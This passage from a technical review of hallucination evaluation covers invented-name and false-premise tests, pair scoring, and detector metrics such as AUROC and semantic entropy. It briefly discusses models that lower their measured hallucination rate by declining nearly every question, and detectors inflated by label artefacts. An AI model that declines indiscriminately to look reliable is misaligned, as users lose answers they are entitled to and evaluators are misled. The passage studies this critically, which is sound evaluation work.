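Abstentions can also contain confabulations. Jung and Gonen read 64 of them and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. They checked these claims on the web and found something false or non-existent in 11 of the 23 responses. One question asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" had happened. Mistral 7B replied that this was not a widely known incident, but then described another invented one, a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017. The judge's labels miss errors like this.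 An invented name removes the need for an answer key only for claims about the name itself, so other claims in the response still have to be checked against sources.

### Why the test needs real names too

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero on PhantomBench. To test whether abstention was selective, Jung and Gonen also asked eight models about real terms and entities, both common (at least 500 matches in Dolma) and rare (at most 15). The three core models that abstained most on invented names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Their low hallucination rates may therefore be partly due to a general tendency to decline.

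Across 64 combinations of model, question and name type, abstention rates on invented names had a correlation of 0.78 with those on rare names, but only 0.31 with those on common names. Jung and Gonen conclude that invented names can stand in for rare ones, which are harder to test because reliable answers are scarce. But the correlation also means that models may be responding to how unfamiliar a name is rather than to whether it exists. Ardoin and colleagues used real names like Nelson Mandela and insulin, which are too easy to expose this. A fair comparison would match an invented protein with a real but obscure one.

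Bang and colleagues report both kinds of failure for the same models in HalluLens, although their questions about real things do not match their questions about invented ones. For one test, they mixed words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to make 8,000 new names, such as the animal *Penapis lusitanica*. For another, language models made up businesses, events and products, including a printer brand called JetPrintIMIO. The false acceptance rate is the share of prompts to which a model responds as if the invented thing exists.

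Models accepted the mixed names far more often than the made-up businesses, events and products. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the mixed names and 19% of the others, and Claude 3 Sonnet accepted 60% and 13%. A mixed name gives a model more clues about what it might refer to. For instance, *lusitanica* suggests an animal from Portugal. Some of the mixed names may also be real, because Bang and colleagues checked them only against the databases they came from. The database for living things had about 145,000 records, while biologists have named well over a million species.

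The table compares how often models declined questions about invented things with how often they declined answerable questions from Wikipedia. The difference between the two rates measures selectivity. It is zero for a model that always declines, always answers or declines at random. All the models date from 2024.

| Model | Declined, invented names | Declined, real questions | Difference in points |
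|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93% | 57% | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 83% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 16% | 54 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63% | 57% | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 4% | 54 |
| Mistral 7B | 14% | 8% | 6 |

Llama 3.1 8B ranks second on invented names alone, and Mistral 7B ranks last. Their selectivity is almost the same, because Llama declined nearly everything and Mistral answered nearly everything. GPT-4o ranks in the lower half on invented names but ties for first on selectivity.

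The differences are only a rough guide. The Wikipedia questions ask for precise details, such as who played the flute on a particular album, while the questions about invented names ask for a general description. A small model may have good reason to decline the Wikipedia questions, which are harder. Using the same request for real and invented names would remove this uncertainty.

### False premises about real things

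A question can also attach something untrue to a real person or thing. "In which year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Literature?" has no answer, because she won her prizes in physics and chemistry. Replacing "Literature" with "Chemistry" produces a matched question with a true premise, and the answer is 1911. A model that gives a year for the literature prize has confabulated, just as it would have if it gave a year for an invented prize.

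Unlike a question about an invented name, a false-premise question requires an answer key that shows the grader what is wrong with the premise. For example, a judge prompt in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) supplies the false assumption and the correct information. The judge scores a response 1 if it challenges the assumption, even implicitly, and 0 if it continues as if the assumption were true.

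Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, describe several earlier datasets. CREPE (2023) took its questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about 25% of the questions had false premises. FalseQA (2023) contained some questions with true premises and some with false ones. Its makers used these to train models to spot false premises, and mixed in ordinary questions so that the models would not get worse at answering those.

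Recent models still accept many false premises. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested widely used models on health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning models were 2–11% more accurate than models without reasoning, but they failed to challenge 26–42% of the false premises. Their accuracy also depended on how strongly the question expressed the premise, so testers need to use the same wording when comparing models.

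Anthropic runs a similar test on its own models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of charts from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview rejected 80% of false premises, Claude Opus 4.6 76% and Claude Haiku 4.5 57%. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these figures are not comparable with those in its earlier system cards. A LessWrong post, *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest or does the system card*, suggests that the original chart's caption, "Dishonesty rate", is a mistake, since the title and context point to an honesty rate. Read literally, the caption would make Mythos Preview the worst of the group.

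These rejection rates have the same limitation as abstention rates on invented names, because a model could raise them by challenging every question. Wang and colleagues found this problem in practice when they compared ordinary prompting with methods designed to catch false premises, including instructions to look for them, extra training, and procedures that extract and check each assumption. In almost every setting, methods that did better on false premises did worse on true ones.

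They traced the problem to the checking step. In one experiment, they gave models individual assumptions from questions about cancer and asked whether each was true. Gemini 3 Flash, without search or reasoning, correctly rejected 93 of 100 false assumptions but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. Web search made little difference. The model did better on assumptions about facts from Wikidata, a public database, rejecting 92% of the false ones and accepting 74% of the true ones.

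Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found that about 13 had false premises. If 100 cancer questions had the same mix, with one assumption each, then at the rates above Gemini would catch about 12 of the 13 false assumptions but also reject about 58 of the 87 true ones. Roughly five out of six of its corrections would be wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that patients may well hold more false beliefs about cancer than typical users do about everyday subjects, which would make this proportion somewhat lower.

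### Scoring both halves of a pair together

A joint score gives credit only when the model handles both questions in a pair correctly. For pair j, let rⱼ be 1 if the model answers the real or true-premise question correctly and 0 otherwise. Let vⱼ be 1 if it rejects the invented name or false premise and 0 otherwise. With n pairs,

pair score = (1/n) Σⱼ rⱼvⱼ

The table compares this with a simple average of the two halves. The model that always answers and the one that declines at random are assumed to be right whenever they answer a real question.

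| Behaviour | Real half | Invented half | Average | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines everything | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Declines half of all questions at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Declines every invented name and is right about 70% of the real ones | 70% | 100% | 85% | 70% |

A model that always declines or always answers gets a pair score of zero. Averaging gives it 50%, which can be higher than the score of a model that makes a serious attempt at a hard test.

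Most publications give only the totals for each half, and these do not fix the pair score. If R is the share correct on the real half and V the share correct on the other half, then

max(0, R + V − 1) ≤ pair score ≤ min(R, V)

The score reaches its upper limit when the model's successes on the two halves overlap in as many pairs as possible, and its lower limit when they overlap in as few as possible. If successes on the two halves were independent, the score would be R × V. A tester has to record the results pair by pair to calculate the exact score.

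*KnowHal* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,200 pairs of questions about images. The positive question in each pair asks about something true, and the negative one contains a false premise, such as an object that is not in the picture or a false claim about the thing it shows. The possible pair scores below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | True premise | False premise | Average | Possible pair score |
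|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 49% | 68% | 36–49% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 74% | 58% | 66% | 32–58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68% | 40% | 54% | 8–40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 31% | 52% | 4–31% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the older GPT-5.2 on true premises but worse on false ones. Gemini 3 Flash clearly beats GPT-5.6 Sol on the pair score, since their ranges do not overlap, but either Gemini or Qwen-VL-Max could rank first. The models did worst on false premises that required outside knowledge, where GPT-5.6 Sol was right only 12% of the time. Because the questions are about images, the models may have failed some by misreading the image, so these figures are not reliable estimates for text questions.

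Li and colleagues use the simple average as their overall score. They also report a "hallucination proneness score", which is the relative drop in accuracy from true to false premises:

proneness = (1 − V / R) × 100%

A lower proneness score is meant to be better, but a model can get one by doing badly on true premises. InternVL3.5-8B scored 38% and Gemini 3 Flash 43%, although Gemini was far more accurate on both true premises (87% against 54%) and false ones (49% against 33%). Li and colleagues therefore advise reading the score together with accuracy on both kinds of premise.

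Wang and colleagues instead weight the two halves by how often each kind of question occurs. They score responses from 1 to 5 and calculate

expected score = 0.13 × false-premise score + 0.87 × true-premise score

Weighting the two halves by how often such questions occur gives a better estimate of how well a model would serve typical users, but it strongly favours accepting premises. A model that never challenged a premise would score 1 on the false-premise half and 5 on the other, for an expected score of 4.48 out of 5. One that challenged every premise would get 1.52. Under these weights, a method that gains a point on false premises is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.15 points on true ones. Wang and colleagues found that plain prompting, with no special instructions, had the best expected score, partly because of the weights. In medicine, where accepting a false premise could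 do more harm than an unnecessary correction, a tester might reasonably give false premises more weight than their frequency alone would.

The pair score treats a sensible abstention as a failure. A model that declines a question about an obscure real protein it knows nothing about fails the pair, even if it also rejects the invented protein. Testers can reduce this problem by first sampling several answers to each real question and keeping only the pairs whose real question the model can usually answer. The remaining pairs test whether the model can tell what it knows from what doesn't exist. But each model ends up with a different set of pairs, so testers should compare models using only the pairs kept for all of them.

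## Scoring a hallucination detector with AUROC

A model's error rate is little help in deciding whether to trust a single answer. A hallucination detector is meant to help by giving each answer a score that should be higher when the answer is wrong. Software can then withhold the most doubtful answers or look them up. AUROC, the usual measure of a detector, measures how well it picks out the wrong answers, not how often the model is wrong.

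### Computing AUROC by hand

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher detector score than a randomly chosen correct one. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. Suppose a grader has marked seven answers. The three wrong ones have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the four correct ones have 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong answer with each correct one gives 12 pairs.

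| Score of the wrong answer | Correct answers with a lower score | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 4 of 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 3 of 4 |

The wrong answer has the higher score in 10 of the 12 pairs, so AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, a tester flags every answer that scores above a threshold, lowers the threshold step by step, and plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of correct answers flagged. The area under the curve is the same number as before, 10/12.

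AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all seven would leave it unchanged, so a high AUROC does not mean that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of error. AUROC also doesn't depend on the model's error rate. If there were ten correct answers at each of the four scores instead of one, the error rate would fall from 43% to 7%, but AUROC would still be 0.83.

### What a flag is worth when errors are rare

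To act on a detector's scores, someone has to choose a threshold. Suppose one threshold catches 80% of wrong answers and also flags 20% of correct ones. If t is the first share, f the second and π the share of all answers that are wrong, then the share of flags that are right, called precision, is

precision = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

| Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged, per 1,000 answers | Correct answers flagged, per 1,000 answers | Precision |
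|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but most of its flags are correct for a model that often errs and false alarms for one that rarely does. The 5% row is close to the share of GPT-5 Thinking responses that OpenAI reported as containing a major error. A detector that only sorted answers into flagged and unflagged at these rates would have an AUROC of 0.80, about as high as the best-known methods have scored on factual questions.

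A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the 10% row, the detector leaves 740 answers unflagged and only 20 of them are wrong, an error rate of 2.7%. Flagging 180 correct answers may be acceptable if each flag triggers a web search, but may not be if a doctor has to review each flagged answer.

### Precision-recall curves and rejection accuracy

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, the share of wrong answers that the detector catches, as the threshold falls. One way to summarise the curve is to average the precision at each point where the threshold reaches another wrong answer. In the seven-answer example, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, which average 0.81. If each correct answer is replaced by ten with the same score, the precisions become 1/1, 2/12 and 3/13, and the average falls to 0.47, while AUROC stays the same.

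However, the area under this curve means little without the error rate, because random scores give an area roughly equal to the share of wrong answers. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write 238 short encyclopedia articles and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They found inaccuracies in 73% of the sentences, so random scores would give an area of 73 out of 100 for finding them. Using token probabilities, which the next part explains, gave 83. For finding the accurate sentences, random scores would give 27, and token probabilities gave 54. Both results are a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect, even though 83 is much higher than 54.

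The rejection-accuracy curve is closer to what a user would notice. The tester removes the answers with the highest scores and measures accuracy on the rest. In the seven-answer example, accuracy is 57% with all the answers, 67% without the most suspicious one, 60% without the top two, 75% without the top three and 100% after that. The average of these accuracies, from seven answers down to one, is 0.80, which approximates the area under the rejection-accuracy curve (AURAC). Farquhar and colleagues introduced AURAC in their 2024 paper on semantic entropy.

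AURAC depends heavily on the model's accuracy. In this example, random scores would give about 0.57 and a perfect detector would give 0.86. For a model that is right 99% of the time, random scores would give about 0.99. AURAC is useful for comparing detectors on the same answers, but a higher AURAC for a different model may only mean that the model answers more questions correctly.

### Token probability and stated confidence

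The detectors that need the least computation score an answer from the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. Perplexity, the most common of these scores, is the exponential of the average of −ln p over all the tokens, where p is each token's probability. It is 1 if every token had a probability of 1, and it rises with the model's uncertainty.

Averaging over tokens can hide a short error. Suppose a ten-token answer contains a wrong year with a probability of 0.2, while the other nine tokens each have a probability of 0.99. Its perplexity is 1.19. A correct answer with a probability of 0.8 for every token has a perplexity of 1.25, so perplexity wrongly ranks it as more likely to be a hallucination. Scoring each answer by its least likely token would rank these two correctly, but it would also flag correct answers that contain unusual names.

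In *Lowest Span Confidence*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise. They average the token probabilities within each word, average the results for each pair of neighbouring words, and use the lowest pair average as the answer's score. If each token in the example is a word, the score is about 0.60 for the wrong answer and 0.80 for the correct one.

They also found that perplexity's AUROC for Llama 2 7B was 0.82 on TriviaQA but only 0.39 on SQuAD and 0.32 on CoQA, two sets of questions about passages. Values this far below 0.5 mean that wrong answers tended to have lower perplexity than correct ones, so a user who flagged high-perplexity answers would do worse than one who flagged answers at random. Their own method scored between 0.75 and 0.84 on all four question sets they used for this model.

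A detector can also use the model's own confidence as its score. The tester can prompt the model for a percentage, or ask it whether an answer is true and read the probability of the reply "true", a method called P(True). A badly overconfident model can still do well on AUROC. If its stated confidence were 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one, the scores would separate the answers perfectly. P(True) is often weak, however. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested it on three models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters and got AUROCs of 0.63–0.74 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.77–0.81 for the average log-probability of the tokens.

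### SelfCheckGPT

Companies don't always reveal token probabilities, so Manakul and colleagues designed a detector that needs only text. It assumes that a model will give similar accounts of a subject each time if it has learned about the subject, and that invented details will vary.

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write an article at a temperature of 0, then drew 20 more articles from the same prompt at a temperature of 1 and checked each sentence of the original against them. In one version, they prompt a language model to judge whether each sampled article supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and any other answer as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. For a sentence that states a person's birthplace, 14 "no" answers and six "yes" answers give a score of 0.7.

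The other four versions replace the judge with methods that need less computation. One uses BERTScore to measure how similar the sentence and the samples are in meaning, and another uses an entailment model to estimate how strongly each sample contradicts the sentence. A third writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and compares the answers that different samples imply. The simplest counts how often the sentence's words occur across the samples. Manakul and colleagues report considerably higher areas under the precision-recall curve for their approach than for token probabilities.

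The labels were somewhat uncertain. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.75 on whether a sentence was accurate and 0.60 when they also had to separate minor from major inaccuracies. Where they disagreed, the study used the harsher label. The articles were unusually bad by current standards, and many were entirely invented. Such articles are probably easier to detect than a single wrong date in an otherwise accurate one.

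### Semantic entropy

Comparing samples by their wording can exaggerate a model's uncertainty. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are different strings that give the same answer. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the samples by meaning before measuring their spread.

Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1. A language model then judged whether each of two answers implied the other in the context of the question, and the software put them in one group if both did. The simpler version of the score uses only the size of each group. With M answers in total and n_c in group c,

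semantic entropy = −Σ (n_c / M) ln(n_c / M)

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Then

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms.

| Group sizes | Semantic entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

A second version weights the groups by token probabilities instead of counting answers and performs about as well. Neither version uses a reference answer, so groups of 6, 3 and 1 answers get the same score whether the six are right or wrong.

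The researchers tested versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and arithmetic problems. For each question, they graded one further answer drawn at a low temperature and checked whether the entropy predicted an error in it. The average AUROC over 30 combinations of model and task was:

| Detector | Average AUROC |
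|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with worked examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy was also steady, with AUROC scores between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The trained classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. This matters because nobody can train a detector on every kind of question users will ask.

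Long answers need extra steps. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer, then answered each question three times. The detector grouped these answers with the original claim, calculated the entropy for each question and averaged the six results. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, but it required 18 new answers per claim, or 540 for a biography with 30 claims.

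### When the labels favour the detector

AUROC is calculated from the grader's labels, so a detector can score well by predicting the grader's mistakes. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows that this has happened. Many detector studies label an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of shared words, is below 0.3. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", one of the answer's six words matches, which gives a ROUGE-L score of 2/7, or 0.29. The answer is correct but is labeled a hallucination because it is a full sentence.

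The researchers tested detectors on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with labels from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the AUROC on Natural Questions with no worked examples in the prompt. The EigenScore and eRank detectors use the model's activations.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
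| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| EigenScore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.925 | 0.678 |

For both models, eRank is the best of these detectors with ROUGE labels, and semantic entropy is the best with judge labels. The paper reports that perplexity's score for Mistral fell by 45.9%, but this figure divides the drop by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives 31%. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so perplexity lost about three-quarters of its advantage over random scores.

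The new labels raised some scores. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 for Llama, and perplexity from 0.733 to 0.789. The objection also doesn't apply to the main result of Farquhar and colleagues, because they used GPT-4 to compare full-sentence answers with the references.

To check the labels, three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed. They found that 40% of the answers ROUGE labelled as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge labelled as hallucinations. Both methods caught 96% of the wrong answers. The judge's labels were therefore more accurate than ROUGE's, but still included many false positives. Both methods would probably do better on ordinary answers, where they disagree less often.

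### Answer length as a rival detector

Length probably explains much of the gap between the two sets of labels. ROUGE-L penalises long answers, and several detectors also give long answers higher scores. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. A detector like this can agree with ROUGE labels without measuring whether answers are factually correct. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, which added no information, AUROC with ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on Natural Questions.

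They then tried length itself as a detector. The table gives the average AUROC on three question sets, using judge labels and prompts with five worked examples.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Variation in length across ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
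| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

For Mistral, counting the tokens in a single answer did as well as EigenScore and clearly better than perplexity. *The Illusion of Progress* slightly overstates its results when it suggests that length rivals or exceeds semantic entropy. No length score beats semantic entropy on average for either model, although average length comes within 0.02 of it for Mistral.

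The paper suggests that wrong answers are longer because models elaborate on their errors to keep them coherent. Refusals may also contribute, because the study counts them as hallucinations, and a sentence explaining that the model lacks information is longer than a name or a date. Length may therefore score well partly because it picks out refusals, which are easy to find without a detector. Either way, length is trivial to compute, and if a new detector cannot beat it, there is no evidence that the detector picks up anything more.

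### From questions to summaries, code and agents

Most detector studies use short factual questions, and detectors' scores on these don't carry over well to other tasks. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same prompts, sampled answers and GPT-4o-mini labels for each detector. Unlike *The Illusion of Progress*, it left out abstentions. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. SAPLMA is a classifier trained on the model's activations.

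| Detector | Questions | Summaries | Code | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

Every detector in the table scored poorly on summaries. The two versions of SelfCheckGPT scored almost the same on questions, but the BERTScore version scored 12 points higher on both the code and agent tasks. Results also varied by model. Perplexity scored 0.83 on the agent task for this model and 0.66 for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

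Some of these columns are better supported than others, because the questions come from eight datasets, the code from two, and the summaries and the agent task from one each. The agent task requires the model to call software tools correctly, which is quite different from recalling facts.

SAPLMA's lead also calls for caution because its classifier learned from labelled examples of the same task it was tested on, with each dataset split into training, validation and test sets. The other detectors in the table need no such training. A company with thousands of labelled answers for one narrow task might expect a similar benefit, but someone facing an unfamiliar task should not.

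Semantic entropy did much worse in the study by Li, Fang and colleagues than in the one that introduced it. Its average AUROC on questions ranged from 0.59 to 0.66 across the four main models, compared with 0.79 originally and 0.71–0.77 in *The Illusion of Progress*. They drew five samples instead of ten and included multiple-choice questions and questions with a supporting passage, so the lower figures don't show that either earlier result was wrong. A detector's AUROC means little unless it is reported with the task, the model and the number of samples.

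The main table of the published results has more than 500 AUROC values for individual detectors. Many are barely above 0.5 but none is below it, which is odd because detectors that work no better than chance should fall below 0.5 about half the time, and Qiao and colleagues found values near 0.3. The evaluation probably reversed a detector's scores whenever its AUROC was below 0.5. If so, the weakest results are overstated, since a user without labels could not know when to reverse the scores.

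Combining datasets before calculating AUROC can also produce a high value for a detector that only distinguishes hard questions from easy ones. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of an easy question set and 90% of an equally large hard one, and a detector gives every hard question the same high score and every easy question the same low score. Within each set, all its scores are tied, so it cannot separate wrong answers from correct ones and its AUROC is 0.5. On the combined set, its AUROC is 0.90.

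Something like this may have happened in *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which trained a classifier on 31 measurements, including semantic entropy and whether answers survive rephrasing. Its AUROC was 0.81 on seven datasets combined, but only 0.54–0.75 when the researchers trained and tested it on each dataset separately. Error rates ranged from 27% to 85% across the datasets. Smaller training sets could explain part of the drop. Even so, for a reader who cares about one kind of question, the AUROC on that kind alone is more useful.

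### Errors that a model repeats with confidence

If a model gives the same answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0 whether the answer is true or false. SelfCheckGPT would also miss a repeated error, because every sample would support the false sentence. Token probability has a related problem, since a model can assign a high probability to a false answer.

Suppose a model is sampled repeatedly and gives the same answer every time to all the questions it gets right, and to 30% of those it gets wrong. Even if semantic entropy catches every other error, its AUROC cannot exceed 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85, because the repeated errors tie with the correct answers. No threshold can catch the repeated errors without flagging every answer, even though 0.85 looks like a good score. If the model then learns the facts behind all the varied errors, its error rate falls by 70%, but the detector's AUROC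 falls to 0.5 because only the repeated errors remain.

Common misconceptions are one source of repeated errors. Zhou, Medina and Chawla found that average log-probability scored 0.77–0.81 on TriviaQA but 0.55–0.60 on TruthfulQA, which is built around popular false beliefs. Classifiers trained on the models' activations did better on TruthfulQA, mostly scoring between 0.7 and 0.8.

False documents can have a similar effect. In another experiment, the same researchers had a language model rewrite the passages that accompany questions so that they supported wrong answers. On questions that the models mostly answered correctly without a passage but mostly got wrong with the altered one, the researchers' measure of uncertainty stayed low, and in some cases fell, even though the passage conflicted with the answer the models usually gave without it.

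Confident errors also occur when a model knows the answer and nobody has misled it. To show this, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, first had to establish what each model knew. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a fact as known if all six answers matched the reference and as unknown if none did, and set aside the few questions in between. About two-thirds of TriviaQA questions and a third of Natural Questions counted as known.

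They then put new text before the known questions. Some versions instructed the model to be accurate, some imitated a hesitant user, and one described a student who only needed to pass a test. With this text added, the models got 4–14% of the known questions wrong. Llama had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt included a request for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

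Simhi and colleagues tested whether the labels "known" and "unknown" reflected a real difference by steering the model, which means adding to its activations a direction learned from correct answers. Steering supplies no facts, so it should help more when the model has already stored the right answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions and 5–7% of those on unknown ones. This supports the method, but not conclusively, because the known questions were ones where a change of prompt had just turned a right answer into a wrong one, and almost any further disturbance might turn some of them back.

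Finally, the researchers counted how many errors on known questions were confident. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from correct ones in samples of equal size. Between 9% and 43% of the errors fell on the confident side of the threshold. With semantic entropy, the range was 15–31% for the instruction-tuned versions of the three models, the kind people chat with.

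These percentages are not shares of all answers. Even the highest figures, 43% of 14%, amount to confident errors on only about 6% of known questions. The study did not measure confident errors on unknown questions, which made up about 30% of TriviaQA and more than 60% of Natural Questions, so the overall share could be much larger.

The confident errors also seem too consistent across prompts to be random noise around the threshold. With semantic entropy as the measure on Natural Questions, the overlap between the confident errors under two different prompts was 13–27%, compared with 4–10% for random samples of errors of the same size. Instruction tuning seems to make confident errors harder to spot. About a fifth of the original Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least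 0.9.

### Whether repeated errors count against semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues reply that they designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define narrowly as arbitrary errors. They think repeated errors have different causes and need separate solutions. Because their tests counted every wrong answer, including the repeated ones, they consider 0.79 a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

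The reply works for popular misconceptions, which no amount of sampling would expose, but less well for the polar bear example. An irrelevant instruction changed Llama's answer from right to wrong, which is arbitrary by any ordinary standard. Semantic entropy can miss such an error because it varies only the random seed and keeps the prompt fixed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending the method by rephrasing the question, and the results in *HACK* are a good reason to do so.

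The distinction is also less useful to users than to researchers. Someone who sees a low entropy score cannot tell whether the model's answer is correct or consistently wrong, and a consistent error does the same damage as a confabulation. A detector that misses consistent errors may still be useful, but a low score should not be presented as evidence that an answer is true.

Another option is to compare answers from several models, which may not share the same false beliefs. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, calculated semantic entropy over about 40 answers divided equally among the models in a team. They drew the teams from 15 models and tested them on 11 sets of questions. For 586 teams of strong and similarly capable models, AUROC averaged 1.8% higher than the best member's and 5.6% higher than the median member's, with the same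 number of answers.

Teams of stronger models beat their best member more reliably than teams of weaker models do. Till and colleagues suggest that this is because capable models guess less randomly and so repeat their errors more often, which leaves more for other models to correct. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, checking a model only against itself will become less effective as models improve. But the gains from teams are modest, and models trained on much of the same web text will probably share many of its misconceptions.

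## Deciding whether a measured difference is real

Suppose a model answers 1,000 closed-book questions once each. The grader marks 790 responses correct and 120 wrong, and the model declines the other 90 questions. Another 1,000 questions from the same source would produce slightly different counts, so each rate needs a margin of error before anyone compares it with another model's.

### Margins of error for a single run

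Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests thinking of a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. The standard error estimates how much a score would vary from one draw to the next. For a share r of n items,

standard error = √(r(1 − r) / n)

95% interval = r ± 1.96 × standard error

If a tester repeated the procedure many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For errors per question, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000), or 1.0 percentage points, and the margin is 2.0 points. For errors per miss, the standard error is √(0.571 × 0.429 / 210), or 3.4 points, and the margin is 6.7 points.

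| Measure | Result | Number of items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 1,000 questions | 76–82% |
| Errors per question | 12% | 1,000 questions | 10–14% |
| Errors per attempt | 13% | 910 attempts | 11–15% |
| Errors per miss | 57% | 210 misses | 50–64% |
| Net score | 67 | 1,000 questions | 63–71 |

Errors per miss has the widest interval mainly because it uses only the 210 questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Shares near 50% also vary more than shares near 0% or 100%.

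The margin for errors per miss depends on how many questions the model misses. At the same 57% rate, it would be 14 points for a stronger model that missed only 50 questions and 3 points for a weak model that missed 800. Errors per miss therefore become less certain as models improve, unless the test grows too. The invented figures match the rounded scores of Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions. With that many questions, the margins would be about 1 point for errors per question and 4 points for errors per miss.

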